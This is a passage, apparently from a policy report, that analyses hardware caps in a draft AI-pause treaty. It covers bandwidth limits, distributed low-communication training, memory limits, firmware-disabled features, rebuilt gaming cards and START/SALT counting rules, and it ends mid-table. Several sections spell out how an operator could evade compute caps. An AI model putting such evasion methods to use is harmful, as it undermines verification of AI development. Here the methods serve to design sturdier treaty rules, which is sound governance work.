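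That last omission matters because operators often read prompts on one set of chips and write answers on another. Huawei's system does this and moves each conversation's stored context between the two sets over a fast network. A limit on the links between the sets would severely impair inference, so the pod's boundary has to enclose both. Inspectors would need to know how the operator serves its models to decide where one pod ends.

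### Training with much less communication

The main objection to relying on links is that developers can now train models with far less communication than the usual methods need. In DiLoCo, a method published in 2023, each site holds a full copy of the model and trains it alone for many steps. The sites then exchange only the overall change in their parameters, combine the changes and continue. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that sites can go up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of performance. Developers can also shrink each exchange by rounding the numbers, or by sending the largest changes first and the rest later.

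The bandwidth savings are large. According to *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), keeping the chips busy 90% of the time while training a 5-billion-parameter model in two data centres takes 183 gigabits per second with ordinary training and 3 with the paper's own method. On slower lines of 100 megabits per second, ordinary training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model used 1% of the chips' capacity and DiLoCo used 36%, according to *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026). Doubling the line speed raised DiLoCo's figure to 53%.

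Several groups have trained sizeable models over the internet. The operation counts for the two larger models in this table are estimated at six operations per parameter per token.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ |

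*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) described its run in March 2026 as the largest of its kind. The company 0G points to a test with 107 billion parameters, but presents it as a demonstration of a training framework. The Covenant-72B run had about 20 participants at a time, each with eight B200 chips (Clark, 2026, *ImportAI 449*). They exchanged updates every 30 steps and compressed each participant's update by a factor of 146, from 288 GB to about 2 GB.

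Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. That is slightly above the 65.6% of Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in the usual way on nearly twice as many tokens. Lidin and colleagues caution that the two models also differ in their data and training methods. Clark compares Covenant-72B to a good model from 2023 or 2024. Another distributed run, Consilience, did much worse. The checkpoint that Lidin and colleagues tested scored 24.2%, about what random guessing would achieve.

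Covenant-72B's training run used nearly half as many operations as it would take to reach the ban threshold in MIRI's draft, so slow links alone clearly cannot enforce that threshold. The run was still tiny by commercial standards. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* implies about 5 × 10²⁶ operations for Grok 4, roughly a thousand times as many.

Low-communication training also wastes some of the computing power it gathers. Training a model across eight sites instead of one has the same effect as cutting its training compute by a factor of 1.5, and Epoch AI extrapolates this to a factor of six for 10,000 sites. It estimates that internet-based runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier training has grown fivefold a year. It still doubts that internet-based runs will catch up this decade, mainly because their organisers would struggle to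 gather enough chips.

Governments and large companies already have the chips, and they can afford faster connections between their sites. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026) argue in *Pooling Europe's compute* that distributed training could let Europe combine about 123,000 H100-equivalents now scattered among clusters too small for frontier work. This weakens the CSIS argument that what matters is how many chips a country can gather in one place. A cap applied to each site separately would miss a national programme spread over several sites.

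### What the objection does to each use

Low-communication training weakens the grouping rule more than it weakens a limit on bandwidth. People have already trained models together at speeds far below the draft's 25-gigabit threshold, so separate sites could cooperate on a run without exceeding it. The draft partly deals with this by also grouping chips that their operator has networked to work together, but to apply that rule an inspector would have to find out what the chips were doing.

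A low cap on processing speed is a better safeguard here than a lower bandwidth threshold. Each of Covenant-72B's participants used eight B200s, which amount to 18 to 20 H100-equivalents, depending on the version. Each would therefore have exceeded the draft's limit of 16 on its own, however it was connected to the others.

A regulator can set a bandwidth limit far below the speed of an ordinary internet connection. Scher and Thiergart allowed for low-communication training methods when they chose their limit. They assumed that developers could exchange updates one-hundredth as often and compress them a hundredfold, which would reduce the traffic from 131 GB per second to 13.1 MB per second. That is still about 150 times what they expect inference to need, and a limit of 125 KB per second would slow such a training run by a factor of about 100.

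Scher and Thiergart's assumption of a 10,000-fold saving in communication was a rough guess, but later results haven't exceeded it. Covenant-72B's methods cut the data sent by a factor of about 4,400 compared with sending 32-bit gradients at every step, or 2,200 compared with the 16-bit gradients they used as a baseline. In the prototype, the monitor also flagged a run that used a low-communication method, because its occasional exchanges were much larger than inference traffic.

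The margin depends heavily on the limit chosen. At 1 MB per second instead of 125 KB, Scher and Thiergart's hypothetical run would slow down by a factor of only 13. Better compression would narrow the margin further, while image generation and faster chips would raise the permitted traffic. An agreement would need a procedure for revising the limit.

Lucid Computing relies on limits to memory as well as bandwidth. DiLoCo requires each site to hold a complete copy of the model, and training takes much more memory than inference. The company considers a model with 60 trillion parameters, by its estimate ten times the size of current frontier models. Training it would require 480 TB of memory, and a rack designed to serve today's models has 13.5 TB, so one copy would have to be split across 36 racks, which would send activations to each other over the slow links between them. The company estimates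 that this would make training at least 350 times slower.

The argument about memory is sound for models that large, but the 350-fold figure deserves little weight. It comes from an AI-generated analysis of a system nobody had built, and the analysis wrongly puts the largest public DiLoCo-style runs at about 10 billion parameters. Lucid Computing also says the estimate does not cover training a model that fits in one rack.

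### Training inside a pod

Limiting a pod's outside traffic does not restrict the computation inside it. At the 50% utilisation and 8-bit precision that MIRI's draft assumes, 128 H100s would take 25 years to perform 10²⁶ operations but only three months to perform 10²⁴. Pods of this size could therefore help enforce a ban on new frontier models, but not the much lower ceiling in the draft. Smaller pods would take longer, but they would also prevent operators from serving large models efficiently. DeepSeek, for example, uses groups of 144 GPUs for this.

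Changes in how developers train models could also make a link limit less useful. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the model to favour the better ones. Making the attempts is inference, and it can take most of the computing power. In INTELLECT-2, a reinforcement-learning run that drew on more than 800 nodes, generating attempts used four times as much compute as updating the model, according to Epoch AI. Slow links would delay sending each updated model to the nodes that generate attempts, but most of the work could continue between updates.

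Link speed is therefore a poor substitute for total processing power as the thing a cap counts, but a treaty could use it as a condition for letting operators exceed a low limit. For example, an operator could be allowed to run thousands of chips for inference in a declared data centre if it divided them into pods with only slow links to anything outside the pod. The operator would still have to declare every chip, and inspectors would need a way to check for training within each pod.

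## Should a cap count memory?

NVIDIA's H200 has the same TPP as its H100, but it has 141 GB of memory instead of 80 and reads it at 4,800 GB per second instead of 3,350, according to NVIDIA. Buyers evidently value the difference, since *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* puts the price of an H100 at $25,000 to $30,000 and an H200 at $30,000 to $35,000. A cap on processing speed alone would let a party swap every H100 for an H200 without using any more of its allowance.

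Memory capacity determines how large a model a group of chips can hold, while memory bandwidth determines how fast the chips can read the model, and so how fast it can generate text once trained.

### How much memory a model needs

A chip that runs a model needs room for the parameters and for the context of each conversation. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 70 GB at 8 bits each. For the context, Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid (2026), in *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI*, give this formula:

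context memory = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number × tokens

The factor of 2 is for the two sets of numbers, called keys and values, that each layer stores for every token. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers with 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers each, so at 8 bits it needs about 160 KB per token. A conversation of 128,000 tokens, roughly the length of a long novel, takes up about 20 GB. The parameters bring the total to 90 GB, which is too much for an H100 but fits in the H20's 96 GB.

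Training needs much more memory. With 16-bit arithmetic, the usual method stores 16 bytes for each parameter: two for the parameter itself, two for its gradient, four for a more precise copy of the parameter, and eight for two running averages that set the size of each adjustment. The model sizes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) imply the same total, or about 14 bytes with 8-bit arithmetic.

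| Use of a 70-billion-parameter model | Bytes per parameter | Memory | H100s needed | H20s needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running, 8-bit | 1 | 70 GB | 1 | 1 |
| Running, 16-bit | 2 | 140 GB | 2 | 2 |
| Training, 8-bit | About 14 | 980 GB | 13 | 11 |
| Training, 16-bit | About 16 | 1,120 GB | 14 | 12 |

These are minimum figures, since they leave out conversations and the intermediate results of training.

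A limit on memory capacity restricts training models much more than running them. MIRI's draft treaty requires monitoring above 1,280 GB. That is enough memory to train a model of about 91 billion parameters, but it could hold a trained model of more than a trillion parameters at 8 bits per parameter. Someone could therefore run DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, while staying below the threshold.

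### How bandwidth limits writing speed

Because a chip has to read the model's active parameters again for each token it writes, bandwidth sets a ceiling for a single user:

tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

The table applies it to a dense 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits, ignoring the context. A dense model uses every parameter for every token.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth | Ceiling for one user |
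|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,000 GB/s | 29 tokens per second |
| H100 | 15,824 | 3,350 GB/s | 48 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 GB/s | 57 |
| H200 | 15,824 | 4,800 GB/s | 69 |

The H20 has 15% of the H100's TPP but a higher ceiling. Its bandwidth figure comes from *Think Before You Grid-Search* (Liu, 2026), a study of how to serve models efficiently. The study also lists the H20's 8-bit speed as 296 TFLOP/s, which gives the TPP of 2,368.

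The H20 loses so little because the arithmetic takes hardly any time. An H100 needs 21 milliseconds to read the 70 GB and only 0.07 milliseconds to do the calculations for one token. The H20's slower arithmetic takes 0.47 milliseconds, still a small fraction of its reading time.

This explains why two think tanks described the H20 so differently. The Institute for Progress (IFP) wrote in April 2025 that it was 20% faster than the H100 at inference, and its memory bandwidth is higher by almost exactly that much. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls the H20 an estimated six times less powerful than the H200, which is close to the ratio of their TPPs. Each comparison is accurate for only some kinds of work and would be misleading if applied to all of them.

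### Serving many users at once

Operators rarely use a large chip for one person at a time. Each time the chip reads the model's parameters from memory, it uses them for all the simultaneous conversations, so adding conversations increases the arithmetic but not the time spent reading parameters.

Liu calculates that an H100 can perform about 590 8-bit operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory, and an H20 about 74. Each conversation needs two operations per one-byte parameter, so arithmetic speed becomes the bottleneck at about 37 simultaneous conversations on the H20 and about 295 on the H100. Above about 295 conversations, the H100 can write 6.7 times as many tokens in total as the H20, which matches the ratio of their TPPs.

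Processing speed would then be the right thing to count if conversations were short, but each conversation adds its own context to store and read. The figures below show roughly the maximum output of a server with eight H100s and one with eight H20s, each running the same 70-billion-parameter model for as many people as it can. They account for memory reads and arithmetic, but not the time the chips spend exchanging data.

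| Length of each conversation | Eight H100s | Eight H20s |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 110,000 tokens per second | 17,000 |
| 8,000 tokens | 19,000 | 15,000 |

With short conversations, the H100s produce more than six times as much output as the H20s. With longer ones, their lead shrinks to about a quarter, because they run out of memory before they can hold enough conversations to keep their arithmetic units busy.

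NVIDIA's comparison of the H100 and H200 also illustrates the value of memory capacity. The H200 produced 90% more output with Llama 2 70B, according to *Sustainable AI Training via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (2025). Its 43% higher bandwidth explains only part of that gain, and its arithmetic is no faster. The rest comes from handling more requests at once. A footnote on a datasheet from NVIDIA (2023) shows that the H100 handled 8 at a time and the H200 handled 32. The effect is real, although NVIDIA chose a test that suits the H200, since a 70 GB model nearly fills an H100.

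The number of conversations that fit in memory also depends on software. Liu calculates that 16 H20s running a DeepSeek model with 671 billion parameters can handle about 70 conversations of 8,000 tokens if every chip keeps the context of every conversation, and about 644 if each context is on only one chip. Liu did not measure these limits, but a ninefold difference on identical hardware is a good reason for a treaty to count installed gigabytes rather than the number of users a system can serve.

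### Long reasoning and reinforcement learning

Memory matters more to a cap on AI development if developers use inference to build models as well as to serve customers. IFP argued in 2025 that they had begun to do so, using inference to generate training data and to produce the attempts that are scored in reinforcement learning. Newer models also wrote long chains of reasoning before they answered.

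Long attempts at a problem need especially large amounts of memory. A model generating 48 tokens per second takes 11 minutes to write an attempt of 32,000 tokens. A developer can run many attempts at once but can't have different chips write successive parts of one attempt at the same time, because each token depends on the tokens before it. By the end, each attempt's context occupies about 5 GB. Eight H100s would have enough memory for roughly 110 such attempts, and their arithmetic units would be idle more than 90% of the time.

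Ali and colleagues make a similar argument about agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps and call other software to do it. They go a bit far in saying that an agent's work runs at an effective batch of one, since an operator can serve many agents together. But they are right that serving more agents does not make any one of them finish sooner.

AI laboratories rarely publish how they divide their computing power between training and inference, so most of the evidence is indirect. The clearest public case is INTELLECT-2, the reinforcement-learning run in which generating attempts took four times as much compute as updating the model. Large purchases also suggest that inference needs a lot of compute. Ali and colleagues cite OpenAI's agreement with Cerebras for 750 megawatts of inference capacity, and the $20 billion that NVIDIA paid to license the inference-only design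 of Groq, another American chip company. Estimates from before 2026 are less useful. IFP quotes Jensen Huang's figure that inference made up 40% of the use of NVIDIA's chips in early 2024, and a forecast that inference would need 4.5 times as much compute as training by 2026.

Of these figures, only the one for INTELLECT-2 separates inference that improves a model from inference for customers. The figures as a whole support counting memory in some way, but they are too vague to base a threshold on.

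A cap of 10,000 H100-equivalents could allow 10,000 H100s or about 66,800 H20s. The H20s would have eight times as much total memory and bandwidth. They would also cost more to buy and power, but a country that mainly wanted to generate long attempts might find that worthwhile.

### Why MIRI's draft gained a memory limit

The 2025 version of MIRI's draft measured unmonitored clusters only by processing speed, with a limit of 16 H100-equivalents. This favoured chips with a lot of memory for their speed. Apart from chips like the H20, which NVIDIA deliberately slowed down, these are mostly older models, because processing speed has grown faster than memory.

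| Chip | Memory of one chip | Memory per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 96 GB | 642 GB |
| A100 | 80 GB | 254 GB |
| H200 | 141 GB | 141 GB |
| B200 | 192 GB | 84 GB |
| B300 | 288 GB | 84 GB |
| H100 | 80 GB | 80 GB |
| Rubin | 288 GB | 33 GB |

The B200 and B300 figures are for the versions in ordinary servers. The versions in NVIDIA's racks are faster, so both have about 76 GB per H100-equivalent.

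Memory is valuable to someone training a model across many small sites because the usual low-communication methods require every site to hold a complete copy of the model. Rahman, a researcher at MIRI, concluded from a simulation that a well-funded developer could break the draft's ban on large training runs even if every cluster it used was below the draft's limit on processing speed.

In April, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) announced the amendment that adds a 1,280 GB memory limit. Chips with more than 80 GB per H100-equivalent reach this limit before the speed limit. Rubin chips reach the speed limit well before the memory limit, so the amendment mostly affects existing chips and future chips built for inference.

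The memory limit leaves an evader with two bad options. One is to train a smaller model at each site and feed it far more data than is efficient for its size. The other is to split each copy of the model across several sites, which must then send intermediate results over slow links. Rahman estimates that the largest model one unmonitored site could train falls from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. An evader would need about five times as many sites to produce an equally good model, and a model trained with 10²⁵ operations would cost about 50% more. (MIRI's April announcement had said that the cost would nearly double.)

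A 50% increase in cost would hardly stop a government. The larger number of sites probably matters more, since each one needs equipment, electricity and staff, any of which could reveal the operation. Rahman himself makes this argument and rates the memory limit as only moderately effective against both states and private groups. His numbers are also uncertain, because the experiments behind his simulation used models of at most 16 billion parameters, with no more than 16 copies training together, and he extrapolates to models and networks many times larger.

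The draft still has no limit on memory bandwidth. For chips with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the capacity limit partly restricts bandwidth too, because the same memory stacks provide both. The A100 provides 25 GB per second of bandwidth for each gigabyte of memory, the H100, H20 and B200 about 42, and Rubin about 70. A cluster of any of these chips with 1,280 GB of memory would therefore have between 32 and 90 TB per second of bandwidth, a much narrower range than a limit on processing speed would allow.

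### Scientific and commercial machines

One objection to a memory limit is that it would apply to many machines not used to develop advanced AI. Rahman expects this to be a minor problem, because workstations with four to eight GPUs and standard servers with 640 GB of memory would stay below the threshold.

That is true of a server with eight H100s and of one with eight H200s, which has 1,128 GB of memory, but not of every eight-chip server.

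| Server | Speed (limit: 16 H100-equivalents) | Memory (limit: 1,280 GB) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight H200s | 8 | 1,128 GB |
| Eight AMD MI325Xs | 10.6 | 2,048 GB |
| Eight NVIDIA B100s | About 14.6 | 1,536 GB |

The AMD and B100 servers would need monitoring only because of the memory test. So would a university cluster of 17 A100s, which has 1,360 GB of memory but only the processing speed of 5.4 H100s. Rahman also writes that only clusters with 4,000 GB or more would have to register, which doesn't match the 1,280 GB limit he proposes.

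The burden on owners would be real, because the draft requires them to move covered clusters into declared facilities, but they could keep using the clusters for permitted work. The largest scientific machines would be covered anyway, since Scher and colleagues give "every supercomputer" as an example of a covered cluster. The draft could let its technical body exempt smaller scientific machines. That body can already exempt training runs in areas such as medical technology, but it can't exempt hardware.

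### Memory in other places

A limit also has to specify which memory counts. The draft's limit applies to "accelerator memory", but MIRI's announcement describes the same limit as applying to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is only one kind of accelerator memory. *MemExplorer* (2026), a study of memory designs for inference chips, considers four kinds: HBM, the graphics memory used in gaming cards (GDDR), the low-power memory used in phones (LPDDR), and SRAM, which is built into the processor.

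Intel's planned Crescent Island chip has 160 GB of low-power memory and no high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so none of its memory would count toward a limit on HBM. Under the draft's wording, fourteen of NVIDIA's RTX Pro 6000 cards, with 96 GB of graphics memory each, would exceed the 1,280 GB limit. The limit could therefore apply to rendering farms, which make images for films, although Rahman says it would spare them because their cards use graphics memory instead of HBM.

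SRAM is much faster than HBM but takes up space on the processor chip, so a chip can hold very little of it. Cerebras's wafer-sized processor, the WSE-3, has only 44 GB of SRAM but can read it at 21 million GB per second. Ali and colleagues report Cerebras's claim of 2,100 tokens per second for each user of Llama 3.1 70B, while independent tests of services running models of that size on GPUs found about 30 to 200. A cap based on memory capacity would therefore count very little for such a machine, despite its speed.

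The speed limit covers only part of this gap. It might not cover a WSE-3 on its own, because Cerebras's advertised 125 petaflops assumes sparsity, as Ali and colleagues note, and H100-equivalents exclude it. It would cover Groq's chips when they run a large model. Groq's first chip has 0.23 GB of SRAM, so holding a 70 GB model takes more than 300 of them. Together, they would have at least 58 H100-equivalents of processing speed, enough to require monitoring regardless of their memory.

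Ordinary server memory is a harder case. SambaNova, another American company, sells a processor with 64 GB of HBM and up to 1,500 GB of ordinary memory attached to it. A rack of 16 has 1,024 GB of HBM, which is below the limit, and up to 24,000 GB of ordinary memory. In a typical GPU server, the main memory is attached to the general-purpose processor, and the GPUs reach it over PCIe at about 64 GB per second. Reading a 70 GB model that way would take more than a second per token, so this memory is a poor substitute for HBM when generating text.

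In training, 12 of the 14 or 16 bytes per parameter store the precise copy and the running averages, which the program needs only once per training step. Developers can keep these in ordinary memory, though this slows training, and they sometimes do so when a model is too big for their GPUs. They could therefore train models with more than 91 billion parameters under the 1,280 GB limit.

Counting all the memory in every server would leave nothing out, but it would also cover the databases and web servers that fill ordinary data centres. A better definition would count any memory that an AI chip can read above a stated bandwidth, wherever that memory is located. A threshold of 500 GB per second, for example, would include HBM, SRAM and fast graphics memory but not memory reached over PCIe. Inspectors would have to accept that some data structures used in training could be stored in memory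 that isn't counted.

### Compressed models

Developers can also fit a larger model into the same memory by using fewer bits for each parameter. At 4 bits, the 70-billion-parameter model takes up 35 GB, compared with 70 GB at 8 bits. Its maximum speed on an H100 doubles to 96 tokens per second, because the chip has half as much data to read. If a memory limit were intended to stop people from running models above a certain size, each halving of the bits per parameter would double the size of the largest model that fits under it.

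Moving from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic halves the memory needed to run a model but reduces the memory needed to train it only from about 16 bytes per parameter to 14. Developers can also store the 12 bytes left unchanged at lower precision, though errors there can build up over a long training run. The smaller saving in training is another reason to treat a limit on memory capacity mainly as a restriction on training.

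Mixture-of-experts models need less memory bandwidth because they use only a few of their parameters for each token, but the whole model still has to fit in memory. The saving shrinks as more people use the model at once, because their tokens go to different experts. Liu calculates that in a model with 256 experts, of which each token uses 8, 64 simultaneous conversations would together need about 87% of the experts at every step. A regulator who estimated the required bandwidth only from the parameters used for each token would get a figure much too low for a busy service.

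Compression weakens a memory limit over time, but better algorithms also weaken a limit on processing speed, because they reduce the operations needed to train a given model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) favours thresholds based on operations, but acknowledges that better algorithms weaken them and that memory can keep chips from reaching their rated speed. Regulators would need to revise either limit as methods improve.

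### Capping the supply of high-bandwidth memory

Governments could limit how much HBM reaches chip makers instead of counting the memory in each cluster. SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. According to IFP, NVIDIA's H200 competes with the leading American AI chips for manufacturing inputs, including HBM, advanced wafers and packaging. Limiting the supply of HBM would therefore also limit how many such chips anyone could build.

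A cap in gigabytes would loosen over time, but more slowly than a cap on the number of chips. One million GB of HBM is enough for any of the following.

| Chip | Number of chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 12,500 | 3,900 |
| H100 | 12,500 | 12,500 |
| B300 (rack version) | 3,470 | 13,200 |
| Rubin | 3,470 | 30,700 |

Processing speed per gigabyte of memory rose about eightfold from the A100 to Rubin, compared with 28-fold per chip.

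Production is also a good place to intervene because AI chips are useful for only a few years, while a factory can supply new ones for many. *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies commentary on MIRI's draft treaty, makes this point and warns that a country could join the treaty, build up its own chip industry and then withdraw. The same concern would apply to a country building its own HBM factories.

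A cap on memory supply has serious drawbacks, because it doesn't cover memory that is already in chips or warehouses, and advance notice gives buyers time to stockpile. Plans for the US controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) leaked almost six months before the controls took effect in December 2024, and Huawei used the time to buy a year's supply, according to IFP. Treaty negotiations would probably take longer than six months and be harder to keep secret.

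A supply cap would also encourage manufacturers to use other kinds of memory, as Cerebras, Groq and Intel already do for inference. It would make little difference to who gets the chips, since it would limit the world's total without determining how to divide it. It would also need South Korea's cooperation, although the draft's governing council initially includes only the United States and China. China has a strong incentive to develop its own supply, because US controls have already cut off much of its foreign supply.

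HBM makers' sales records may be more useful than a cap on their output. Each chip model contains a known number of stacks (five for the H100), so inspectors could compare the stacks sold with the chips that manufacturers declare. If the three companies shipped 10 million stacks in a year and the declared chips, spares and rejects accounted for only 9 million, the missing million would be enough for 200,000 H100s.

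## What if hardware is altered, replaced or reloaded after it is counted?

An inspector's count describes a site on the day of the visit. Afterwards the owner can change what the site does without changing the number of chips in it:

- Reconfiguration changes what the counted hardware can do, for example by turning on a feature that the manufacturer had disabled.
- Replacement puts newer chips in the places of old ones.
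- Reloading puts a different AI model into the same chips.

Under a cap on TPP or memory, replacing chips would change the count at the next inspection, because the new chips have different ratings. The count could miss a reconfiguration, and a reload would never change it, because every rating stays the same.

### Features that the manufacturer has switched off

Manufacturers often sell chips with some parts disabled. They can do this through firmware, the built-in software that controls a device, or by burning out fuses, tiny links in the silicon.

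Firmware limits have a poor record. In 2021 NVIDIA roughly halved the speed at which its RTX 3060 gaming cards could mine Ethereum, to keep them away from cryptocurrency miners. It said that the chip, firmware and driver checked one another to prevent the limit from being removed. Within weeks NVIDIA accidentally released a test driver that lifted the limit on some machines, and in 2022 the mining company NiceHash offered software that restored full speed on most cards with this kind of limit. Earlier, owners of AMD's Radeon HD 6950 copied the firmware of a more expensive card onto theirs and gained 128 extra processing units, for a total of 1,536. A government would have more skill and money than these hobbyists and miners.

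A chip like the H20 has the H100's full-size die but only 15% of its TPP. If burnt fuses impose that limit, buyers can't remove it with software. If firmware imposes it, an update might raise a declared stock of 100,000 H20s from about 15,000 H100-equivalents to nearly 100,000. An inspector couldn't tell from the data sheet which method was used.

MIRI's draft treaty would let its technical body limit the operations per second, memory bandwidth, number formats and links that chips in declared facilities may use. These limits would have to be enforced, and Scher and colleagues expect that owners could get around the security features of current chips. They cite an estimate that features able to withstand attacks by states would take two to five years to develop. Until then, inspectors would have to confirm on site that a speed limit set in firmware was still in place.

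### Partitions, reprogrammable chips and gaming cards

Software can divide one H100 into up to seven partitions, which cloud companies rent to different customers. Once the customers' jobs have stopped, an administrator can rejoin the partitions with a few commands. A site that declared only the partitions in use could therefore understate its capacity.

Field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs) are chips whose circuits the owner can rearrange after purchase. Loading a new design takes seconds, although engineers may need months to write it. Microsoft put FPGAs in its servers to rank search results and handle network traffic, and in 2017 it showed the same type of chip running a neural network at 39.5 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That is a TPP of 316, about 2% of an H100's. FPGAs of that generation were therefore a minor loophole, but a definition limited to chips sold for AI would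 not have covered them.

Gaming cards are a bigger concern because they need no redesign. The RTX 4090 can run AI software as sold. NVIDIA's driver licence forbids most use of its gaming cards in data centres, but the licence doesn't change the hardware.

Workshops in China have gone further by moving the processor from a 4090 to a new circuit board with 48 GB of memory instead of the original 24. A room with 47 ordinary 4090s has a combined TPP of about 248,000 and 1,128 GB of memory, just below both of the draft's limits for an unmonitored cluster. Rebuilding the cards this way would raise their total memory to 2,256 GB, well over the limit of 1,280 GB, without changing the number of processors or their TPP.

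### Rewired networks

Technicians can reconnect a group of chips by moving cables, which takes hours or days in a large hall and is easy to spot on camera. Optical switches make the same change without anyone entering the room. Google's TPU v4 system, described by the company in 2023, joins blocks of 64 AI chips through switches that redirect light with tiny movable mirrors. Operators can assemble up to 64 blocks into one system of 4,096 chips, and the mirrors move in milliseconds.

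Shared optical switches would be a problem for proposals to keep chips in small pods with slow links between them, because an operator could separate the pods for an inspection and rejoin them afterwards. It would be safer to have no fast path between pods, so that joining them required new cables.

Rewiring inside a building is less of a problem for the draft's definition of a cluster, because chips in the same place count together however the operator connects them. Between buildings, the bandwidth test covers only working links. Two sites with fifteen H100s each and an unused fibre between them would exceed the limit only once someone connected equipment to the fibre.

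### Declared or potential capacity

A regulator can count hardware by what its owner declares or by the most it could do. The two methods can give very different results for the same equipment.

| Hardware | As declared | At its potential |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H20s | 15,000 H100-equivalents | Up to 100,000, if the disabled circuits could be restored |
| 100 H100s, each with one of seven partitions in use | 14 H100-equivalents | 100 |
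| 47 RTX 4090s | 1,128 GB of memory | 2,256 GB, after rebuilding |
| One block of 64 TPU v4 chips | 64 chips working together | 4,096, with 63 other blocks |

The draft treaty leans towards judging chips by their potential, since it covers any that "could be configured" for AI, including hardware that owners can effectively repurpose. But this wording only determines whether a chip falls under the treaty. The draft measures computing power by adding up the chips' TPP, and it doesn't specify whether a disabled circuit contributes to that total.

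Negotiators faced the same problem with missiles, because an owner could later add warheads to a missile with room for more. The United States Department of State's *START Treaty* deals with this in several ways.

Under START, a new type of missile counted as carrying the largest number of warheads that its owner had released, or practised releasing, in a test flight. For many new types, including those with a single warhead, the number could not be lower than 40% of the missile's throw-weight divided by the weight of the lightest warhead tested on it, rounded down. If a missile could throw 2,000 kg and its lightest warhead weighed 150 kg, it would count as carrying at least five warheads, even if it carried only one.

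START let each side reduce the number of warheads it declared on existing missile types, by up to 1,250 in total. For a reduction on the Minuteman III to count, the United States had to destroy the platform that held the warheads and fit a new one. The same rule applied to other missiles if the reduction was more than two warheads. START allowed no such reductions for the heaviest missiles, such as the SS-18, which had the most room to spare.

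A cap could follow the same logic as START. A chip would count at a lower speed only if the manufacturer had made the change permanent and a laboratory had confirmed it. A minimum rating could cover doubtful cases. If every chip had to count for at least 40% of what its die could do with everything working, an H20 would have a TPP of about 6,300 instead of 2,368, on the rough assumption that its die could match an H100.

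Counting every chip at its full potential would be simpler but too strict. Even an ordinary H100 uses only 528 of the 576 Tensor Cores on its die, because the spares allow for manufacturing defects. Counting circuits that may never have worked would overstate the H100 by about 9%. It would also remove the incentive to make permanently limited chips, which a treaty ought to encourage. The best rule is probably to count a limited chip at its full potential only if the owner could remove the limit without the manufacturer's help.

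SALT II dealt with uncertainty by counting launchers by type. According to its text in The American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, if either country had tested one launcher with a multiple-warhead missile, all launchers of that type counted as multiple-warhead launchers, except test and training ones. Aircraft could be exempted only if they had a visible difference related to what they could do. The Soviet Union, for example, had six months to alter 31 Myasishchev tankers so that they plainly could not serve as bombers. By that standard, a chip without the connectors for a fast link might deserve an exception, but a chip restricted only by a software partition would not.

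SALT II also restricted a part that would have made a conversion possible. The Soviet Union agreed not to build the SS-16, an intercontinental missile, or its third stage. The medium-range SS-20 used the SS-16's first two stages, so a stock of third stages could have turned SS-20s into SS-16s. Restricting parts would help where a conversion needs specialised ones, such as high-bandwidth memory, but it would do little to stop the rebuilding of gaming cards, which takes only circuit boards and ordinary graphics memory.

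### Refilling a capped site

Suppose a treaty allows a site 10,000 chips, whatever their speed. The owner replaces a quarter of them each year with chips that are 2.5 times as fast, about the speed ratio of NVIDIA's B200 to its H100.

| End of year | Original chips | New chips | Total, in original chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 7,500 | 2,500 | 13,750 |
| 2 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 17,500 |
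| 3 | 2,500 | 7,500 | 21,250 |
| 4 | 0 | 10,000 | 25,000 |

The site never uses more than its 10,000 slots, but its capacity grows by 150%. If the cap were measured in H100-equivalents, the owner could install only 4,000 of the new chips after removing all the old ones.

Electricity would slow this down. Ten thousand H100s draw up to 7 megawatts, and the B200s in NVIDIA's racks use about 1,200 watts each. Without a larger power supply, the site could run about 5,800 B200s, equivalent to about 14,600 H100s. A limit on the number of chips alone would let the site's computing power grow by nearly half within the existing power supply, and by more if the owner upgraded it.

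How fast owners replace chips depends more on economics than on wear. In 2025 Microsoft and Alphabet spread the cost of servers over as much as six years in their accounts, Meta used five and a half years, and Amazon had just shortened its period for some equipment from six years to five. An owner can run a chip for longer than these accounting estimates or discard it sooner.

New production can quickly overtake what is already installed. In October 2025 Huang said that NVIDIA had sold 4 million Hopper GPUs in total and that he expected 20 million Blackwell and Rubin GPUs to ship by the end of 2026. He was counting dies, two to a package, so the 20 million GPUs are 10 million packages. Even if none were faster than a B200, they would provide 25 million H100-equivalents, about six times the whole Hopper generation. This was a company's forecast of its own sales, but if a treaty recorded only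 the chips in place when it took effect, its record would soon be out of date.

Scher and colleagues argue that old chips will still matter as new ones are produced, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world total. A hidden data center with 10,000 H100s can do the same work whether the world has one million chips or thirty million.

### Limits on installed chips, on all chips and on production

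The effect of refilling depends on which chips the treaty limits. In the example above, the owner has also removed 10,000 working H100s and has to put them somewhere.

| What the treaty limits | What the owner may have after four years |
|---|---|
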